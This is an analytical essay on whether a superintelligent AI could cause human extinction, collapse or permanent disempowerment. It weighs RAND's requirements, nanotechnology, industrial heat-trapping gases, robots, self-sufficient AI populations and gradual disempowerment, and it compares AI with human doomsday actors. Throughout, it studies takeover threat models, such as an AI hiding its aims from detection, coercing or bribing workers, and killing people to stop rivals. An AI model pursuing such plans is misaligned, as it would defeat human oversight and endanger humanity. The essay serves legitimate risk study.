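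When a person works with an AI model, the person may be the weaker part of the pair. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the models alone did better than beginners who used them, presumably because the beginners asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Similarly, in a laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. A superintelligence could choose experienced helpers, tell them what to do next and ask to see the results, rather than wait for a beginner to ask the right question.

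A test on beginners can also make a model look more capable than it is, because the beginners supply hands, eyes and legal access to a building, which the model lacks. If a future model enabled half of them to finish the tasks, that would be alarming evidence about the risk of terrorism, but it would not show that the model could do the same work alone.

Researchers would learn more by giving an AI system a harmless biological project, an automated laboratory and no human help, and recording where it got stuck. If it stopped whenever a machine jammed or a delivery was wrong, people would still have a good deal of control over the physical work. If it solved those problems itself or persuaded someone outside the experiment to solve them, the beginners' 5.2% success rate would be very little reassurance.

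## Which other technologies, existing or yet to be invented, could it use?

Torres writes that a superintelligence could use an existing doomsday technology or create its own. Besides nuclear weapons and pathogens, the existing candidates include heat-trapping industrial gases and robots, though today's robots are limited. Machines that build things molecule by molecule are still only a proposal, although researchers have begun to demonstrate individual steps. Inventions that nobody has thought of yet are the hardest to assess.

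### Gases that trap heat

The RAND team also examined climate change. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, even if AI accelerated it, because people would move to places that were still habitable, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team found that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces each year, would make the whole Earth too hot for people to live on.

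Remote communities might survive a nuclear war or a pandemic, but they would have no refuge from this scenario. According to The Sociable, the full study calls it "a true extinction threat" that might refute the team's own hypothesis. It also says it is unclear how AI would help bring the scenario about.

A superintelligence could use these gases without inventing anything, but to produce 300 megatons in ten years it would have to make about 82,000 tonnes a day. This would take factories, raw materials, energy and workers on the scale of a major industry. RAND also expects the machine would have to hide its purpose, its actions and their effects. This would get harder as the industry grew, since each new factory would have suppliers and neighbours. Scientists can also detect gases in the atmosphere far from where they were released. A machine that stored the gases to release them later would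 have to explain the stockpile.

People who discovered the plan early could close the factories, but removing gas already in the air would be very hard. The estimate of a few hundred megatons comes from one small team, so climate scientists should check it independently. Even if it is right, a machine that could run such an industry for years without being stopped would already have a great deal of control over people, and might have easier ways to harm them.

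### Robots and autonomous weapons

RAND concluded that AI would need either human help or "generally capable robotics" to act on the physical world. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, would meet only a small part of that need. A million armed drones that each killed one person a day would take about 22 years to kill 8 billion people, even if nobody hid or fought back. The drones would also need ammunition, electricity and repairs. They would be more dangerous if used to intimidate people or to hunt the survivors of some other catastrophe.

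Robots that could do almost any physical job would matter more, because they could replace the people who keep a superintelligence running. Suppose this took 1,000 different jobs, from mining copper to replacing a cooling pump. If robots could do 990 of them, the superintelligence would still depend on people for the other ten. That dependence would end if robots could do every job, including building more robots. If 10,000 robots doubled in number each year, there would be about 10 million in a decade.

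Laboratories provide some of the clearest evidence of how far robots were from this in 2026, because researchers there have connected AI to equipment and measured the results. *Infrastructure First* (2026) reports that a robot scientist called Adam can start up to 1,000 experiments a day with little human intervention. But Adam works in a laboratory that people arranged for it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that take actions, says that an automated laboratory may be highly integrated but capable of only a narrow range of movements, or dexterous but hard to connect to an AI agent. A robot that could walk into an unfamiliar power station and repair it would be a much bigger step towards independence than a faster version of Adam.

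### Molecular nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s for building things by putting reactive molecules exactly where a designer wants them. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he envisioned "assemblers" that could build anything with complete precision and no pollution, according to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He also warned that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines would both threaten life on Earth.

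Copying is important because a single assembler would be far too slow. Drexler expected that molecular machines could perform around a million steps per second. If each step added two carbon atoms, one machine would need about 800 million years to make a gram of material. A useful factory would need an immense number of machines working at once, and the obvious way to get them would be for machines to build more machines. With enough energy and raw material, one machine weighing a trillionth of a gram would become a tonne of machines after about 60 doublings.

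In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky suggested that a self-improving AI might become superintelligent within weeks, and imagined it getting its first molecular machines by ordering custom-made molecules from commercial laboratories. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that molecular nanotechnology, or something better, would be useful for an extremely wide range of goals. If so, a superintelligence would have a reason to develop it whatever its goals were. In the passage Torres quotes, Bostrom imagines nerve gas or mosquito-like robots emerging simultaneously from every square metre of the globe. One-gram devices, one for each square metre of land, would weigh about 150 million tonnes in total, so the scenario is much more plausible if they can copy themselves.

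*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a 2001 claim by the chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". He reasoned that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the available space and too sticky to let go of what they were holding. The book replies that these objections apply to building with mechanically positioned molecules, not to self-replication, which living cells already do.

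Drexler and Smalley argued about this in an exchange of letters that Baum introduced in 2003. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and the molecules' atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, as in ordinary chemistry. He noted that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, do precise chemistry without fingers.

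Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. He argued that an assembler that used something like enzymes would have the limitations of a living thing, and one that did not would require a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that he meant a factory small enough to fit on a desk, with computers and conveyors and with no enzymes or swarms of roaming nanobots. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but he thought it would usually be the wrong one and expected very few reactions to work reliably.

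Their main disagreement was therefore about how many useful reactions a machine could control by position alone. Only experiments could settle that, and for years there were few. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus about whether the technology was feasible or when, if ever, anyone might develop it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) still described the technology as in its early stages and said that older, speculative papers often dominated the literature.

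Two papers from a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, have since provided better evidence. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers fixed molecules to a surface, each holding up a pair of carbon atoms. They brought a flat piece of silicon towards one of the molecules until the carbon pair bonded to a chosen spot on the silicon, then pulled the silicon away with the carbon attached. By repeating this, they arranged nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X.

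They also built short chains by attaching new pairs to carbon already in place. Building two chains side by side took four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. At those rates, all four steps would succeed in about 70% of attempts.

The companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the result depends on the molecule used. On unprepared silicon, the researchers got the outcome they wanted only about 40% to 60% of the time with simple movements, and could plan no more than about five steps in a row. They then redesigned the molecule to remove silicon atoms, partly by replacing a germanium atom in it with carbon. The new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

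These experiments support Drexler against part of Smalley's argument. The reactions took place in a vacuum, without water or fingers, and position largely determined the result. Drexler had said chemists should change the molecule when a reaction went wrong, and doing so improved reliability. But Smalley's doubts about the range of possible reactions remain, because the company has demonstrated only a few. Its researchers also have an interest in the technology succeeding, so independent replication would be useful.

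The experiments are still very far from a nanofactory. Cowie and colleagues worked at about −269 °C and stopped to take an image each time they moved the surfaces slightly closer together. Even if each step succeeded 97% of the time, only about 5% of 100-step structures would be free of errors unless the machine could correct its mistakes. Nothing that either team made can build anything else. A superintelligence might be very good at designing better molecules for this work, but it would still have to test whether they behaved as it predicted.

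### Inventions that nobody has thought of

If human brains cannot form certain concepts, as Torres argues, a superintelligence might find ways of manipulating the world that would look to us like "pure magic". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, without assuming that human thought has permanent limits. Someone playing chess against a much stronger program can be confident of losing without being able to predict the program's moves. Similarly, our inability to say how a superintelligence would defeat us is not evidence that it would fail.

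The argument has roughly these steps:

1. People have discovered only some of the technologies that the laws of nature allow.
2. A much better mind could discover others.
3. Some of those would be dangerous, and people would have no defence ready.
4. So a superintelligence might defeat humanity even if every technology we know of was inadequate.

The history of nuclear weapons makes the first three steps plausible. Someone who listed the world's most dangerous technologies in 1900 would have left out the atomic bomb. But the same history suggests that turning an idea into a weapon can take years. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Nobody knew that uranium could split until chemists in Berlin found evidence of it in an experiment at the end of 1938. The first bomb wasn't ready until 1945, and building it required huge industrial plants. If a superintelligence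 had to go through similar stages, people would have opportunities to notice and stop it.

The comparison with chess is weakest here. A chess program has all the rules, starts with as many pieces as its opponent, and can work out the consequences of a move without making it. A superintelligence might start with very few resources in the physical world, and it would not have all the rules in advance.

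Some of the rules are known, though, and greater intelligence would not change them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, describes how rovers on other planets have to schedule a day's activity around the delay in receiving commands. A cleverer operator could send a better plan but could not make the radio signal travel faster than light. A superintelligence might discover new physics, but its theories would have to agree with current ones wherever experiments have shown that the current ones work.

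The argument is also hard to refute. If a critic shows that a proposed weapon would not work, a defender can reply that a superintelligence would have thought of a better one. This might be correct, but the defender could say it whatever the critic found, so it is not evidence that the better weapon exists. Nobody can confirm the argument in advance by describing an invention that people cannot conceive, either. *Extinction of the human species* describes a similar difficulty in studying extinction generally, because extinction would require events that are either historically very improbable or unprecedented.

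Unknown inventions deserve a probability above zero, since new technology has surprised people many times, but a superintelligence would not be certain to find one whenever it needed it. Researchers can at least study how much experimental work an AI system needs to produce an invention that experts did not expect. If that amount fell sharply as systems became more capable, the argument that a superintelligence could use unknown inventions would become more convincing.

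### What thinking can and cannot speed up

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, has tried to estimate how much faster a superintelligence could invent things. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, represents invention as a search through ideas, only some of which work. An agent picks the best idea with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas would work, a more intelligent agent finds the next one faster by a factor of

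*M* = [β<sub>high</sub> + (1 − β<sub>high</sub>)*r*] / [β<sub>low</sub> + (1 − β<sub>low</sub>)*r*]

If β is 0.9 for the superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher, and one idea in 100 would work, the superintelligence finds the next working idea about 8.3 times as fast. Its advantage grows as working ideas become rarer, though never beyond a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), and nearly disappears if almost every idea works.

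Luuk also ran simulations in which a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Even an agent that always chose the best idea had to wait for each test, so it needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical case, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

This illustrates why experiments matter, but it does not prove how long a superintelligence would need. Luuk assumes that a test takes the same time whoever designs it, but a better scientist might settle a hundred questions with one experiment, or find the answer in published data. The limit of nine also depends on the numbers chosen for the two agents. If β were 0.0009 for the weaker one, the limit would be 1,000.

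How quickly a superintelligence could invent new technologies may depend largely on how many experiments it could avoid. If a project takes people ten years, six spent thinking and four waiting for experiments, a machine that thought instantly but needed all the same experiments would finish in four years. If it needed only a tenth of them, it would finish in about five months. People who expect a superintelligence to invent weapons very quickly mostly assume it could avoid nearly all the experiments.

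In mathematics and software, a superintelligence might not need physical experiments. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the repairs to Linux show how much AI can contribute when checking an answer requires only reasoning or running a program. Luuk accepts that his argument is much weaker in purely digital fields. He also does not dispute that a superintelligence could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure, which might require no new science. It could therefore be quick to use existing technologies even if it was slow to develop new ones.

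AI has sped up some parts of laboratory science much more than others. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that AI agents can automate much of the idea generation, planning, analysis and writing, but that researchers still have to confirm a hypothesis with real experiments. For example, researchers learned which of the AI-designed viral genomes worked by testing them on living cells.

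A reliable simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone tests them in a laboratory, as *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) explains. But scientists have to check the simulation against real-world measurements, and it is least trustworthy where none exist, as would probably be the case for an unprecedented invention. The same paper predicts that ideas will become abundant while materials and time on large instruments stay scarce.

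Robots can speed up experiments. *Infrastructure First* contrasts the robot Adam's 1,000 experiments a day with the work of chemists making organic compounds by hand, who rarely complete more than about ten reactions a day. These are different kinds of experiment, so the figures do not show that Adam is 100 times as productive. Running more experiments at once helps only when they do not depend on one another. If each of 50 experiments takes a week and needs the result of the one before, the series will take almost a year however many robots are available.

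Existing AI systems still need people for some of this work. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Coscientist, an AI system built on GPT-4, designed and carried out chemistry experiments semi-autonomously, but this and similar demonstrations do not amount to a general scientist that can work unattended. The paper also describes a 2025 study in which models that answered questions about a field well were not reliably competent in the laboratory. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI is useful as a collaborator while people keep at least one part of the process, such as running the experiments or interpreting the results. A superintelligence would presumably reason well enough to interpret the results itself.

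A machine would need new inventions less if it already controlled people. Existential Risk Observatory argues that it could then order part of the population to kill the rest, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides show that mass killing requires only simple technology.

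## Must it kill everyone, or is taking control enough?

The RAND team asked only whether an AI could kill every human being. An AI that took permanent control of humanity could also cause an existential catastrophe, even if it killed few people or none, and taking control might require much less than killing everyone.

### RAND's four requirements

According to The Sociable, RAND applies the same four requirements to all its scenarios: the AI must aim to cause extinction, control key physical systems, be able to persuade people and avoid detection, and be able to survive without human maintainers. The team concluded that an AI missing any of these would fail. But Vermeer writes in Scientific American that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

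The requirement that the machine aim at extinction is the easiest to dispute, since a machine indifferent to people might kill them for being in its way. But RAND's view makes sense for the attacks it studied. Nuclear weapons or a pathogen would leave survivors in remote places, and a machine whose only goal was to stop people from interfering would gain little from hunting down a few thousand of them.

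However, the survivors could still die from what the machine did next. People have driven many species extinct by clearing land for farms, without wanting them dead. Suppose the machine's industry began with about 20 terawatts of power, roughly what people use today, ran on nuclear energy and grew by 10% a year. In less than 70 years it would release heat equal to a tenth of all the sunlight that Earth absorbs, which would warm the planet far more than people have so far. A machine that did not need a habitable planet might have no reason to stop there. Extinction would then be a side effect, but only if the growth continued for decades and nobody could stop it.

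The machine would need some control over physical systems in every scenario, but it could exercise that control through soldiers and factory workers who obeyed its orders. The better it was at persuasion, the fewer robots it would need. The machine would have to hide its plans only while people could still stop them.

Whether the machine must be able to keep running without people depends on the weapon. Vermeer includes this requirement because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had started to collapse. But the industrial gases in RAND's climate scenario stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Once a machine had released enough of them, the planet would become uninhabitable even if the machine broke down. The Sociable's account does not include surviving without maintainers among the minimum capabilities for that scenario. The requirement also depends on the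 machine's goal. A machine that wanted extinction for its own sake might accept its own destruction, but one that wanted people out of the way so that it could do something else would need to survive.

### Conquest without extermination

In its 2025 reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that those who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. They show enough strength, and weaken their opponents' ability to resist enough, that the rest give up. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 7,800 of the country's 9 million people. The same proportion of today's world population would be about a million people.

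The Observatory adds that a machine might manipulate people's beliefs, or steal money and use it to hire people. It also says that once in control, the machine would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

The comparison with Rotterdam leaves out much of why the Dutch surrendered. Germany had invaded four days earlier, the Dutch army was already losing, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. A machine with no troops or robots to occupy a country could kill just as many people and gain nothing. Bombing alone often fails to break resistance. Britain kept fighting even though German air raids killed more than 40,000 of its civilians in 1940 and 1941, which as a share of its population was six or seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam.

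The Dutch also had reason to think that surrendering would save lives. People who expected a machine to kill them eventually would have less reason to obey it, so it would have to conceal its intentions or make promises they believed. The occupation ended after five years because countries that Germany had not conquered defeated it. A machine could count on unlimited time only if it controlled every country that might defeat it. Still, the example supports the Observatory's main point that breaking resistance can take far fewer deaths than extermination.

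One reader objected that the reply unfairly changed the question. RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that might cause extinction, and loss of control would not make nuclear weapons any more powerful. This is a fair defence of RAND, which answered the question it set itself. But a machine in control could make the same weapons more effective. For example, RAND expects some communities to survive a pandemic by isolating themselves, and such a machine could prevent that. RAND's question is also too narrow to assess existential risk as a whole, since permanent subjection could meet Bostrom's definition without any further deaths.

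Nobody knows how many people a takeover would kill. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author describes as "low-effort", suggests that a large fraction of people would die but that literal extinction is unlikely. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%. The same discussion raises another motive for killing people, to stop them from building a rival AI, but a machine in control could do that by guarding the chips and laboratories instead.

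### When could a machine do without people?

An AI that killed the people who ran its power stations would soon stop working. For this reason Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover at METR, proposed in January 2026 that forecasters predict when a "self-sufficient AI population" will exist. She means a set of AI systems, together with their robots and factories, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

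Such a population would first need robots to maintain the power supply and buildings that keep its existing computers running. It could make room for more copies by improving its software, but eventually it would need new hardware. Robots would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods, the AI systems would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

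Electricity would be the most urgent need, because a data centre stops when its backup fuel runs out, whereas its chips wear out slowly. If 10% of them failed each year, more than half would still work after six years. A machine with a large stock of chips might therefore kill people before it could make new chips, provided that its robots could keep the power on and finish the chip factories before too many of the old ones failed. The plan might fail because of a single part that the robots could not replace. An impatient machine might take that risk rather than wait until it was fully self-sufficient.

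In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, who has written about robots for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

Lee argues that today's robots do not have hands as sensitive and precise as a person's, or bodies that last for years and are cheap to repair. Six years ago he saw small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't. Cotra suspects that the main weakness of humanoid robots is their software, not their bodies. The two might disagree less once a good enough robot existed, since Lee allows only 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million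 robots or more.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know how to deal with particular faults in particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems to do this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Her argument about profit is stronger for chip factories than for the many small suppliers they depend on. For those suppliers, she relies on general-purpose robots becoming available.

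A machine might not have to wait for such robots to take control. Cotra asks Lee about a halfway stage in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. She suggests that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would probably take tens of millions, because mines and telephone cables are scattered around the world and each needs someone nearby. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also describes AI coaching unskilled workers through their phones as a possible step towards a robot economy. He expects human extinction to follow by default, because AI could then pursue its goals better without people.

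During this halfway stage, the machine would have a good reason to keep its workers alive, along with the farmers and doctors they needed. Its dependence on people would delay their extinction but wouldn't stop the machine from subjugating them. The workers could refuse to cooperate, and Lee hopes they would, but the machine might be able to bribe or punish them.

The growth of a robot economy would also be an ambiguous warning. Nobody could hide millions of robots, but companies and governments have strong reasons of their own to build them. Cotra expects a period in which people still do some tasks and nobody is sure whether the AI systems could manage without them. An AI taking steps towards self-sufficiency that its owners had not asked for would be a clearer warning.

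### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. Well-known estimates are hard to compare because they can cover different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's figure could include many outcomes in which people survive, so he might be no more worried than Hinton about extinction.

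Sienicki and Sienicki separate three endpoints, each of which needs its own argument.

| Endpoint | What has happened | What an argument for it must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No human being is alive | Why no group survives anywhere |
| Irreversible collapse | People may be alive, but they can never restore what a viable civilisation needs | Why the survivors could never rebuild |
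| Permanent disempowerment | People may be numerous and prosperous, but they have lost meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it | Why people could never take back control |

Torres's category of stagnation risk would cover both collapse and disempowerment. Nobody could tell these outcomes apart from the death toll. Survivors might rebuild after a plague that killed 90% of people, while a healthy population of 8 billion might be permanently powerless. Permanence is especially hard to prove, because a society that has not recovered after 200 years might still recover later.

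Sienicki and Sienicki also show how to add up the probabilities:

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*)(1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*)

Here *E* means that at least one of the endpoints occurs, *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all the endpoints if that catastrophe happens. Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and that humanity would then have an 80% chance of avoiding every endpoint. This contributes 2% to the probability of *E*. If there is also a 3% chance of permanent disempowerment without such a catastrophe, the total is 5%, and someone who studied only weapons and disasters would miss more than half of the risk.

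Not everyone would call disempowerment an existential catastrophe. If a machine kept people healthy, safe and rich, some might think the loss of control was worth it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that whether disempowerment counts depends partly on value judgements about which kinds of influence matter. Carlsmith was almost certain that permanent disempowerment would count. One reason to agree with him is that people's comfort would last only as long as the machine kept providing it.

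### Catastrophe without an attack

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A *decisive* risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing power, that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An *accumulative* risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total effect may be irreversible.

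Her example takes place in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The problems also get worse through their own effects. When a government increases surveillance, for instance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more. In a society this fragile, a modest shock could start failures that spread from one system to another.

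This kind of collapse could happen without superintelligence and without anyone planning it. But Kasirzadeh's example shows more clearly how a collapse might begin than why it would be permanent. A severe collapse might shut down the data centres and factories that caused it, giving people a chance to start again.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a reason why people might never regain control. Their argument is roughly as follows:

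1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but they do not do so automatically.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence become weaker.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
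5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others, since companies can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.
6. People may therefore become unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. One that got most of its money by taxing AI profits would have less reason to listen to workers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes in history depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. The self-sufficient AI that Cotra describes would remove this dependence on people. A hostile machine could then kill everyone without endangering itself,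 and the economy could do without people even if no machine were hostile.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose the economy grew twentyfold while the share paid to workers fell from 60% to 6%. Workers would have twice as much money. But if competition from AI for land and energy made food and housing five times as expensive, workers could buy only 40% as much of both. If this continued, people could die out without anyone attacking them.

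The process does not fit Torres's idea of an agent coupled with a tool, because no single agent uses a weapon. It also avoids most of RAND's requirements, because nobody has to want extinction, people connect the physical systems themselves, and businesses learn to run without human workers to save money. Giving every AI system the goals its owner intended would not be enough to prevent this, since each system might do exactly what its owner asked.

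Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedback that makes matters worse. He says they describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organise and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He still thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause severe conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

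His criticism is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They think it would fail under competition, because a company or country that kept people in charge would lose ground to others that did not. Whether they are right may depend on how early people resist. A strike by half the workforce would cripple an economy where workers earned 60% of the income, but might barely disturb one where they earned 6%.

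## How does it compare with the people who might cause a catastrophe?

Torres's typology mostly concerns agents who would cause a catastrophe on purpose, though people could also gradually lose control of their future without anyone intending it. Four of the typology's five types are human. To decide who belongs on the list, Torres imagines a future in which everyone on Earth has a "doomsday button" within reach, and asks who would press it. The button removes practical obstacles such as a lack of money, skill or materials, so only willingness matters.

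### The two conditions for deliberate extinction

Torres argues that anyone who pressed the button to cause human extinction would have to be both suicidal and omnicidal. Suicidal here means placing no value on one's own survival after the catastrophe, and omnicidal means wanting every other human being dead. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. If the human species dies out, the person who caused it dies too.
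2. So a person who wants to go on living would not cause it on purpose.
3. Everyone else dies as well, including the person's family, their followers and anyone they hoped to rule or convert.
4. So a person who wants any of these people to live would not cause it on purpose either.

Very few political movements want everyone dead. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), a short essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by destroying humanity. States need people to govern and usually want to survive. Suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots give up their lives for a group they expect to outlive them.

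An agent who wanted stagnation rather than extinction would not have to meet both conditions. Someone might try to cripple civilisation permanently without wanting to kill anybody, and might hope to survive.

The two conditions are a little too strict. Sterilising everyone would end the species without killing anyone, and the person responsible could live to old age. A person who killed everyone else and survived alone would also end the species, since one survivor cannot have children. The conditions fit better for weapons that would probably kill the attacker too.

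### Who would press the button?

Idiosyncratic actors are individuals or groups with private motives. In 1999 two teenagers, Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, killed 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado and then killed themselves. They had also planted propane bombs, which failed to explode but could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres thinks they would have pressed the button if they had come to hate the whole world as they hated their schoolmates. Few people who hate their school go on to hate humanity, but Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems.

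Ecoterrorists use violence to protect the natural world. James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in Maryland in 2010 and demanded programmes that would persuade people to stop having children. Police shot him dead after several hours. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button to sterilise everyone. Most environmental movements are peaceful, and even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants humanity to die out, rejects violence and coercion. Some violent environmentalists want to end civilisation rather than the species. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted to destroy industrial society, so he might have pressed a button to cause its permanent collapse.

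Among religious terrorists, Torres worries most about apocalyptic groups, which believe they are taking part in a final battle between good and evil. On 20 March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, believed that the cult had to start an apocalyptic war. But Aum expected its own members to survive, so it was neither fully suicidal nor fully omnicidal. Torres knows of no major group that has been both, although such a group is possible.

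It is hard to predict from a group's beliefs whether it would cause a catastrophe if it could. Torres's paper lists the Islamic State among movements that have advocated something like omnicide. A few months later, the Bulletin essay argued that the same group would not use weapons of total destruction, because using them would interfere with its plan to control the Middle East.

Torres thinks that rogue states are unlikely to seek human extinction but that one might conquer the world and impose a permanent dictatorship. Nazi Germany is a historical example, and Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it overwhelmingly likely that Hitler would have tried to control the whole world given the means.

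Hitler's last weeks also suggest an exception to the rule that states are not suicidal. In March 1945, with defeat certain, he ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked to prevent the destruction, and many officials did not carry out the order. A ruler can stop caring about survival while others in the government still care, and the outcome then depends heavily on whether subordinates obey.

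### Why a machine could pass both tests

A superintelligence would not have to be suicidal to cause human extinction, because it could outlive the species. This assumes that it could run without people to maintain it.

A superintelligence indifferent to people could cause human extinction without wanting to kill everyone, either as a means to its goal or as a side effect of pursuing it. Most human aims, including selfish ones such as wealth, fame and power, depend on other people being alive, but a machine's goal might not.

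A machine that passes both tests would lack two common reasons for restraint, but it would still need a reason to act. If a button killed everyone and did nothing else, an indifferent machine would have no reason to press it unless people could hinder its goals, while a person who wanted everyone dead would press it anyway. The case for fearing the machine more than that person therefore depends on the claims that people would obstruct almost any goal it had and that it would be far more capable than any human attacker.

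### The five agents side by side

In the table below, (T) marks a cell that follows Torres's two 2016 works and (I) marks an inference. Torres writes more about what the agents want than about practical matters, so most of the inferences are in the lower rows. The last row assumes that the agent has powerful enough tools.

| | Superintelligence | Idiosyncratic actors | Ecoterrorists | Religious terrorists | Rogue states |
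|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Any goal that people obstruct, or hostility (T) | Revenge or private grievance (T) | Saving other species, or ending industrial society (T) | Bringing about a final battle (T) | Defending or expanding territory (T) |
| Number of possible agents | None yet; later one, or many copies (I) | Arguably the most of any type (T) | Few, but perhaps more as the environment worsens (T) | Few, but perhaps more this century (T) | A handful (I) |
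| Skill | Far beyond any person's (T) | Usually low, with rare experts (I) | Often well educated (T) | Mixed; Aum had trained scientists (I) | High, since states can hire specialists (I) |
| Access to tools | Could seize existing weapons or invent new ones (T) | Poor so far, but improving (T) | Poor so far, but improving (T) | Poor so far, though Aum had sarin (T) | Good; some may have nuclear weapons (I) |
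| Need for helpers | Many at first, perhaps none once robots can do the work (I) | None for a local attack, probably several for a global one (I) | Probably several who share the aim (I) | Several, whom the group can supply (I) | Thousands of officials and soldiers (I) |
| Deterrence | Possible while people can still damage it (I) | Weak if the person plans to die (I) | Weak for anyone ready to die (I) | Weak if members expect a reward after death (I) | Strong while rulers want to survive (I) |
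| Chance of detection | Uncertain; it might hide well but need visible resources (I) | Low before the attack (I) | Low for one person, higher for a group (I) | Fairly high for a large group (I) | High, but outsiders may be unable to act (I) |
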